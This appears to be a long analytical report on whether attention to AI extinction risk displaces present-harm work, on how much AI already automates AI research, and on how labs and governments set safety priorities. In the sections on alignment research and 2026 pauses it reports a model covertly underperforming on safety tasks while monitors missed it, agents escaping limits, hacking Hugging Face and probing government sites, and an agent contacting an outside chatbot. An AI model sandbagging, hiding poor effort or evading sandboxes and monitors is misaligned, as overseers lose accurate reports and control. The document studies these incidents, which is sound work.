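European policy offers some evidence that attention to one AI issue can displace attention to others, though the issue that gained attention was compliance, not extinction. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) finds that attention to AI's environmental impact and to the future of work faded after the European Union adopted its AI Act. Enforcement, documentation and risk assessment took up more of the later documents. This change may reflect only the type of document,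 since a law and its guidelines contain more about compliance than earlier ethical recommendations did. There is little sign that existential risk has taken over in Africa. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that AI policies there are mainly about development and that their safety content is overwhelmingly near-term.

Most of this evidence predates the recent alarm in Congress. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, where members raised existential fears as well as pornographic deepfakes and the use of chatbots for sensitive government data. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September members of both parties were floating proposals amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their models. If existential risk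 does displace other subjects in Congress, the effect should be easier to find from 2026 onwards than in 2023.

### Data that would test the distraction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. For example, a critic who claims that talk of extinction distracts by attracting investment has to show that investment rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the extra investment reduced efforts against present harms. A simpler explanation, the paper suggests, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry.

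A proper test therefore needs an estimate of what would have happened without the debate about extinction. Suppose the number of bills on biased software in some legislature rises from 40 to 80 in a year. If it would have reached 100 without the debate, the debate displaced 20 bills even though the total doubled. If it would have reached only 60, the debate added 20 bills.

To test whether the two kinds of work compete for money, researchers would need the date, amount and purpose of each grant, and preferably the applications that each funder rejected. They could then compare foundations that began funding work on existential risk with similar ones that didn't, and see whether grants for present harms fell below their earlier trend. The source of the money also matters, because a donor who would never have paid for an audit of hiring software doesn't reduce funding for such audits by paying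 for research on superintelligence.

Researchers' time is easier to study, because much of the data already exists. In their conference version, Roytburg and Miller count 510 safety and ethics papers in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, so the combined total isn't fixed, although AI research as a whole grew too. Their dataset is public, so someone could follow individual authors from year to year. The distraction argument would gain support if people who took up safety after 2022 had previously worked on fairness and then stopped, and lose support if they had come from computer vision or had just started their careers. Records of job changes and doctoral places would cover people who publish little.

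The number of bills is a poor measure of legislators' attention, because a member can introduce a bill without expecting anyone to debate it. Hearing time, staff time and votes are scarcer, so one issue is more likely to displace another there. Researchers could also offer a briefing on existential risk to randomly chosen legislative offices, then compare what those offices and the others do about present harms over the following year. The same experiment with a briefing on bias or privacy would test whether near-term work draws attention away from preparing for an intelligence explosion.

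## Measurements of AI doing AI research

How soon people need to prepare for an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much AI research AI systems already do. If fully automated research were 30 years away, a funder could reasonably spend this year's money on auditing hiring software and prepare for an explosion later. If it were two years away, a doctoral student who started work today on supervising automated research would graduate after it arrived. AI companies already use agents to write code and run experiments, so checking that these agents do what people ask is both near-term work and preparation for an explosion.

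Anthropic points out that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. The tests are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. On one that asks AI to reproduce research results, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. The evaluation organisation METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure. Much of the remaining evidence comes from inside the companies.

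### What the companies count

In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its research and development work that AI completes autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic had already reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The two figures measure different things. If an engineer tells an AI exactly which function to write and then corrects the result, the function counts toward AI's share of code, but the work doesn't count as autonomous.

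Neither figure measures a speed-up. Suppose the 26% used to take 26% of staff time, AI now does it instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The company would finish its work about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if AI mostly took over easy jobs. The rapid rise is more striking than the level, but the remaining work is probably harder to automate.

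OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. People still choose the tasks and judge the results, and they often intervene along the way. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

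OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days of "research output", but OpenAI was counting running time. An agent that spends all night on a bug that doesn't exist adds as much to the total as one that spends the night fixing a real bug. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more accurately treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too.

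OpenAI took these measurements itself, and an AI agent judged whether the tasks had succeeded. Anthropic has let outsiders check more. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

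METR also saw a private version of the next report, from August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2 but privately called a factor above 2 plausible, so the public version expressed more certainty than Anthropic had. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, which is only trivially different from 2.

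### Choosing experiments

Most of these figures are about carrying out research. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Full automation requires all four rungs, so a company could automate nearly all its coding and still depend on people for direction.

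*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so that a model couldn't do well merely by being a better programmer. The study also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so in less than a year they went from well below the best human attempts to well above them.

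This result weakens the objection that scarce chips would hold back automated research. If AI needs less than half the computing power to reach the same finding, a company can learn more from the chips it has. Faster coding wouldn't help in this way, since it might only lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for chips.

But eight tasks is a small sample, and in each one somebody had already chosen the research question. The head of a research team has to decide which question is worth months of computing power, and may only learn whether the choice was right after a very large training run.

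Choosing experiments well also speeds up only part of AI research. Suppose deciding what to test and learning from the results take 30% of the time between an idea and a better model. If AI does that part 2.3 times as fast and everything else stays the same, the whole process becomes only 1.2 times as fast. The 30% is invented, but the same calculation applies to any AI that is good at some research tasks and not others.

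### From faster staff to faster progress

Even the effect on individual people is difficult to measure. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) ran a new experiment, but a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment understates the gain. METR considers the new data unreliable, though it thinks developers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

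Asking people doesn't solve the problem. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Presumably some of what they did faster was work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been.

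METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to infer the effect from the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic reported. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, standard economic models imply that each researcher's effective output has more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption about wordiness is weak because an AI can easily write 200 lines where a person would have written 50.

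It is just as uncertain how much progress speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research takes this to mean roughly a fortyfold gain, and argues that about fivefold would be enough. If the rate of progress scales as a fixed power of staff productivity, a fourfold productivity gain would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Redwood's reading of Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's own estimate.

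METR therefore tried to measure the progress itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks.

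| Analysis of benchmark scores | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this guess. If the pace doubled for a year and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added nearly ten months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace was instead 1.4 times the old one, AI added about four months' worth.

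Other causes can produce a similar acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Developers can make the switch to reasoning models only once, and it doesn't require automated research. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, so the 80% applies only to the current acceleration.

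Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

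### AI as an alignment researcher

Automated research would be less alarming if AI sped up alignment research as much as other research. OpenAI gives faster alignment research as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher, but says it can't assume safety will keep pace. Early results suggest that AI is good at some parts of alignment research and bad at others that the plan needs.

The best results come from problems that people already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

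That is real alignment research, and companies could use such agents on products right away. But it depends on a reliable measure. A model's deception score can fall because the model has become more honest, or because it now deceives people in ways the test doesn't detect. Agents trying to lower the score may produce either result, and the second is more worrying in more capable models.

Models have done much worse at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. That is about 55 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

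The experts' labels aren't necessarily right, and the 77% figure suggests that people often disagree with them too. A model might occasionally have a good reason to choose the other proposal. But newer models didn't agree with the experts more often than older ones did, which suggests that models haven't become much better at judging safety research.

*TasteVal* and *TASTE* test different skills, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. In *TasteVal*, a model can run an experiment and use the result to choose a better one, while in *TASTE* it has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. Much of the alignment research that matters most for far stronger systems requires the second skill, because nobody can run the decisive experiment until those systems exist.

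An AI also has to do its best on the work people give it. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles in some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

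The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, so it may not reflect hostility to safety. Some tasks involved work such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so good results from one model are weak evidence about the next.

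If the same ratio held more generally, a company would need 1.6 times as many agents on safety as on capabilities to get equal results. A company that knew about the gap could afford this, but the greater danger is that it wouldn't know. If agents tested 100 ideas for supervising a stronger system and reported that 95 failed, the ideas may have been bad, or the agents may not have tried. In capabilities research, the company would soon notice if agents weren't trying, because its models would stop improving. In safety research, it wouldn't notice that agents had wrongly rejected a method until it needed that method.

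These results count against leaving all alignment research to AI, but not against using AI for it. They support having people choose the problems, build trustworthy measures and try to replicate some of the agents' negative results. People have to start this work before agents do most of the research, because those who have stopped doing research will find it harder to notice when an agent's explanation is false.

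It is unclear how much effort companies put into this. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have provided some of the best available evidence about a company's actual priorities.

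### An explosion beginning or better tools

Toner and colleagues describe two ways to interpret AI's growing role in AI research. Some observers see it as the start of the feedback loop that Good described. Others compare it to programmers moving from machine code to modern languages, or accountants from paper to spreadsheets. Those tools made people much more productive without taking over their jobs.

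The workshop's participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues set out four:

- Explosion: AI does a growing share of the work, and research goes from slightly faster than people could manage alone to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as fast.
- Fizzle: AI does a growing share of the work, but the improvements it finds are too small to sustain the loop, and capabilities level off early.
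- Bottleneck: AI automates coding and experiments but not, for example, new research programmes, so the remaining tasks set the pace.
- Expanding pie: each time AI takes over a task, progress turns out to require something new that only people can do.

All four can look the same at first, because in each of them AI writes more code every month and researchers say they work faster. So neither a high share of AI-written code nor a single doubling in the pace of progress distinguishes them.

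Other indicators could. Toner and colleagues propose the ones in the table below, and the predictions follow from the two interpretations.

| Indicator | If an explosion is beginning | If tools are improving |
|---|---|---|
| Progress from a fixed amount of computing power | Speeds up again with each generation of models | Speeds up for a while, then levels off |
| Tasks left to people | Become fewer, eventually including strategy | Change, as people find new work that AI can't do |
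| Delegated tasks | Grow to months, with fewer interventions | Grow, but the hard ones still need frequent help |
| Spending on experiments | Goes mostly to experiments that AI designed | Goes mostly to experiments that people designed |
| Hiring | Falls for research engineers, then for scientists | Continues, for different skills |
| Gap between internal and released models | Widens | Stays about the same |

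The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet clearly favour either reading. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which fits the explosion reading. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". OpenAI's agents still need frequent help and do little planning, as one would expect of tools, but they are improving so quickly that they may not need help for long.

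The first indicator is probably the most informative. An explosion requires AI's improvements to make the next improvements come faster, and a single measurement can't show that. If METR or someone else measures progress again in late 2027 and it is still about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, that would suggest a large but limited gain from better tools. If it is four times as fast, with computing power growing no faster than before, the case for a feedback loop would be much stronger. But this evidence would come late. At four times the old pace, a year's worth of earlier progress takes three months, and a legislature may need longer than that to hold hearings.

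More data may not end the disagreement, because each side can discount unfavorable results and is sometimes right to. Someone who expects slow progress can argue that the tasks AI has automated so far were unusually easy to specify and grade, so the hard part is still to come. If an AI fails at an apparently simple task, such as operating a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects an intelligence explosion can blame the software around the model. It would help if both sides wrote down in advance which results would change their minds, and by when.

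Most of these indicators also depend on companies' willingness to collect and share them. Spending and the gap between internal and released models are commercially sensitive, and companies can choose which numbers to publish. Outsiders can run their own tests, but GPT-6 Astra's scores on such tests depended on its attitude toward the work as well as its ability. Evaluators who want to know how close AI is to automating research will therefore also have to check whether a model is making a full effort.

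## What laboratories, funders and governments do

A company can easily say what its safety work is for, so its statement is weak evidence of its priorities unless its conduct supports it. A laboratory that fears an intelligence explosion could delay a model, move staff or ask for laws that bind it, but it might also do any of these things for other reasons.

### How the laboratories describe their safety work

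OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safety work into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. After public release, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale. The first two stages therefore concern models that customers don't have yet.

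OpenAI still works on everyday harms. The autumn announcements listed in OpenAI's *Safety* include new protections for teenagers and Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI's policy aims are more about frontier models. The three aims in its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* are accountability for frontier laboratories, help for people who defend against cyberattacks, and pacing the frontier. None is specifically about bias, privacy or jobs.

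According to Coinlive, OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was studying how to develop and deploy recursively self-improving systems safely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an argument about risk, backed by evidence, of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous as theirs.

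Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes that federal law require frontier developers to publish how they evaluate catastrophic risks and to hire independent evaluators. It would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. Anthropic's proposals for frontier developers are mostly about catastrophe, but this doesn't mean that it considers the subjects left to the states unimportant.

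In a 2025 paper on its approach to safety, Google DeepMind divides the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. The company considers it plausible that AI will speed up AI research. In November 2026 Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, endorsed a British call for a global pact based on the principle that people must always control AI.

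All three companies describe a safety programme that extends from current products to much stronger systems, and their policy documents focus more on the stronger systems. It would be hard to work out from these descriptions how much effort goes to each, because one safeguard often serves both.

### Amodei on benefits and preparation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued throughout 2026 that society should speed up the benefits of AI and prepare for its dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's January essay on the dangers more for its remedies than for its warnings.

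Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied Anthropic's framework, covered jobs, medicine, civil liberties and geopolitics as well as public safety. He suggested wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process, and he feared that regulators would hold back AI-designed drugs too much, so he wanted them to prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests. He also feared that they would restrict AI itself too little, and wanted compulsory outside testing of frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

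By September, Amodei had decided that spending on safety wasn't enough unless companies also slowed down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

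Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models at the time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant behaviour, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Advocates of near-term work also value what researchers learn from real systems, but Amodei sees the chance to learn from them as a reason to slow down and prepare.

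In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might get ahead, that the benefits of AI are large, and that companies can build it safely. He proposes laws with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier.

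*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The government would be able to block training as well as releases. In June, Amodei had asked only for power over deployment, which wouldn't have covered a model that does research inside the company and is never released.

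A fixed wait would slow current progress only somewhat, because the previous model could keep working in the meantime. It would matter far more in an intelligence explosion. If each model were needed to build the next and building took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait. On the same assumptions, that would allow about 26 generations a year, which is hardly a limit. The rule would also need a good definition of a new model, or companies could avoid the wait by upgrading an old one in small steps.

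### Pauses and delays in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work that they could have sold or built on.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some frontier training | Its agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on internet access |
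| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety |
| Autumn | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety during the first pause. The second pause began after an agent that was supposed to look up information found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more alignment measures, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid developer services kept running, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

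Customers pay for models that persist at tasks, so the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI sales. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

Amodei calls Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is about an eighth. Those shares are not trivial, but both companies stayed among the leaders and kept developing stronger models.

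The pauses may also have hurt OpenAI less than it appears. Two weeks before OpenAI announced the September pause, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for its new model was so high. A company short of chips loses less by pausing if it can use the freed chips to serve customers, though it isn't clear whether OpenAI did so.

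Continuing to train its latest models could also have hurt OpenAI by inviting the kind of regulation it least wanted. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Its president was due at a White House meeting on AI a few days later.

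All of OpenAI's pauses followed failures of existing models, such as an agent breaking into websites, so they don't show that it puts an intelligence explosion first. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of preparation for one, because Amodei says that no security incident prompted it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is stronger evidence still, since its only purpose is to slow the loop in which one model helps build the next.

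### The accusation that Anthropic is racing

The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. It promotes a statement signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, among others. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning of extinction in public while telling investors that self-improvement is a competitive advantage.

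The institute cites an investor presentation, leaked in 2023, that promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". It also cites Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its own code and that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. The institute adds that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had abandoned a promise to pause development that it considered unsafe.

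The abandoned promise is the most damaging item, because it changes what Anthropic committed to do. The share filing is more ambiguous. Companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so the same sentence can be both a warning and an advertisement. The institute also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, but METR could make that estimate only because Anthropic gave it internal data, so a rival that disclosed less would look better on this measure.

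The institute overstates its case when it writes that experts agree self-improvement "will rapidly create systems we cannot control". Surveys of AI researchers at large found no such agreement.

Some people inside Anthropic have made a similar criticism. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him publicly. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger says he believes Anthropic is trying its best but doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

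Amodei's defence is that a responsible company near the front can start a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, because rivals copy its speed as well as its precautions. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could slow down by more than six weeks and keep much of its influence.

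Tegmark is right that Anthropic is building towards what it warns about, and Anthropic doesn't deny it. Whether this is hypocrisy depends on how much Anthropic has improved other companies' behaviour by being a leading AI developer, and most of the evidence that it has done so comes from Amodei.

### Self-interest and sincerity

Critics have long said that talk of extinction serves AI companies, and by late 2026 they could point to specific interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei called for slower development when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. A company in first place has the most to gain if everyone slows down. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", since a large laboratory can afford audits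 that a start-up can't. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, attributed Anthropic's warnings to a "hype train", Scientific American reported.

Lobbying is stronger evidence than timing. The New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose positions they take in public, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Anthropic had generally opposed overriding state AI laws, but it drafted a federal safety bill that would have overridden some of them. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic policy official then withdrew parts of the bill. It also reports that Anthropic's models had affected government websites, and that Amodei did not disclose this when he attended the White House meeting in late September. Anthropic says it informed the government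 once its reviews were complete.

But the warnings have also hurt the companies. Officials from both parties told Curi that AI executives had become a political liability, and a Republican senator complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". A company that wanted only goodwill and customers would talk about cures for diseases instead. Hype also doesn't explain why OpenAI discarded a training run, since it could have kept the model and issued the same warnings.

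A company that cared only about profit would favour rules that burden its rivals more than itself, oppose the rules that burden it most, and slow down only when it would lose little by doing so. The lobbying in Massachusetts fits this description, and OpenAI's pauses may partly fit it. Anthropic's six-week delay fits badly, because nobody had forced the company to wait and competitors could use the time to catch up. Most of the conduct is consistent with executives who believe what they say about the danger but will give up only a limited amount to address it. If so, preparation is not their first priority.

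Amodei's proposals are a better test of the self-interest explanation than his past conduct. He wants a federal law that gives companies no protection from lawsuits for complying with it and leaves states free to go further in most areas. Both provisions would be expensive for Anthropic. If its lobbyists press for them when a bill reaches Congress, self-interest will be a much less plausible explanation. It will become more plausible if the lobbyists quietly trade the provisions away.

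### Counting money and staff

Budgets would be the most direct evidence of priorities, but spending on near-term work is difficult to compare with spending on preparation for an intelligence explosion. For example, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability in response to its own incidents, according to 北京商报. That figure includes both work to stop agents from escaping a test environment, which prepares for stronger systems, and work to make Claude crash less often, which improves a product. Some engineers will do both.

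Public spending raises a similar problem. The £15 million Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute pays for research grants, not the institute's own staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give the British institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at least $84 million a year. IFP lists this under improving the government's ability to understand and respond to automated AI research. But this is only a proposal, and the centre would spend some of the money on other subjects.

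These numbers still give some sense of scale. If each of Anthropic's 150 engineers costs $500,000 a year (an invented but not extravagant figure), moving them for a year redirects $75 million of labour, nearly as much as IFP wants for the whole American centre. One company's internal decision can therefore matter as much as the budget of a national centre, and outsiders may never hear about it.

A fair comparison would also have to count people without "AI safety" or "AI ethics" in their job titles. A lawyer who sues an employer over biased hiring software does near-term work, as does a hospital statistician who checks a sepsis tool. Preparation for an intelligence explosion is easier to find, since more of it happens in a few laboratories, institutes and charities that use the term "AI safety". A count based on organisations' names would therefore miss more near-term work than preparation.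 But a count of grants would understate preparation, because laboratories rarely publish how much computing power they use for safety research, and that computing power can cost more than the researchers. Either error could change which kind of work appears better funded.

### European, British and international bodies

Official bodies outside the United States have made different choices about what to cover.

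| | Present harms | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Detailed duties for AI used in hiring, credit, education and policing | General duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable models |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Reviews evidence on fraud, deepfakes, unreliable systems and jobs | Considers it as one way that progress could speed up before 2030 |
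| UK AI Security Institute | Studies criminal misuse, such as fraud and child sexual abuse material | Tests for abilities relevant to loss of control, and funds alignment research |

The EU's AI Act deals much more directly with a biased hiring program than with an AI that trains other AIs. It classes hiring software as high-risk, so the maker has to check the training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The rules for the most capable models are broader, and they apply mainly to models that a company offers on the European market. A laboratory might have very few obligations to regulators for a model it used only for its own research, which is the kind of model most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

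In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and not on bias. So the institute still works on present harms, but mostly on those that criminals cause, rather than on harms such as a faulty program rejecting a job applicant.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gives the most even coverage of present and future risks. It classes both unreliable products and loss of control as malfunctions. It summarises evidence for governments but makes no policy recommendations.

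### The American objection to slowing down

The United States has the most influence over frontier laboratories, and its government rejects a slowdown. In September President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes". He said that people wanted to stop American progress because America was far ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China won't, and that nothing else will matter if China pulls ahead.

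On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. But VandeHei and Allen pointed out in December that, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, the country had no new laws and no real enforcement. Opposition to slowing down has still allowed some action, but it has left the companies to regulate themselves.

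Many politicians would rather talk about other AI issues. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, told Curi that his party should campaign on data centres and the industry's political money, and protect workers and children. Curi writes that executives' focus on catastrophe has turned a complicated debate about regulation into "an impossible moral panic". This is a new form of the distraction argument, in which talk of catastrophe makes ordinary rules harder to pass. It may be true, but officials who never wanted the rules also have reason to blame the people asking for them.

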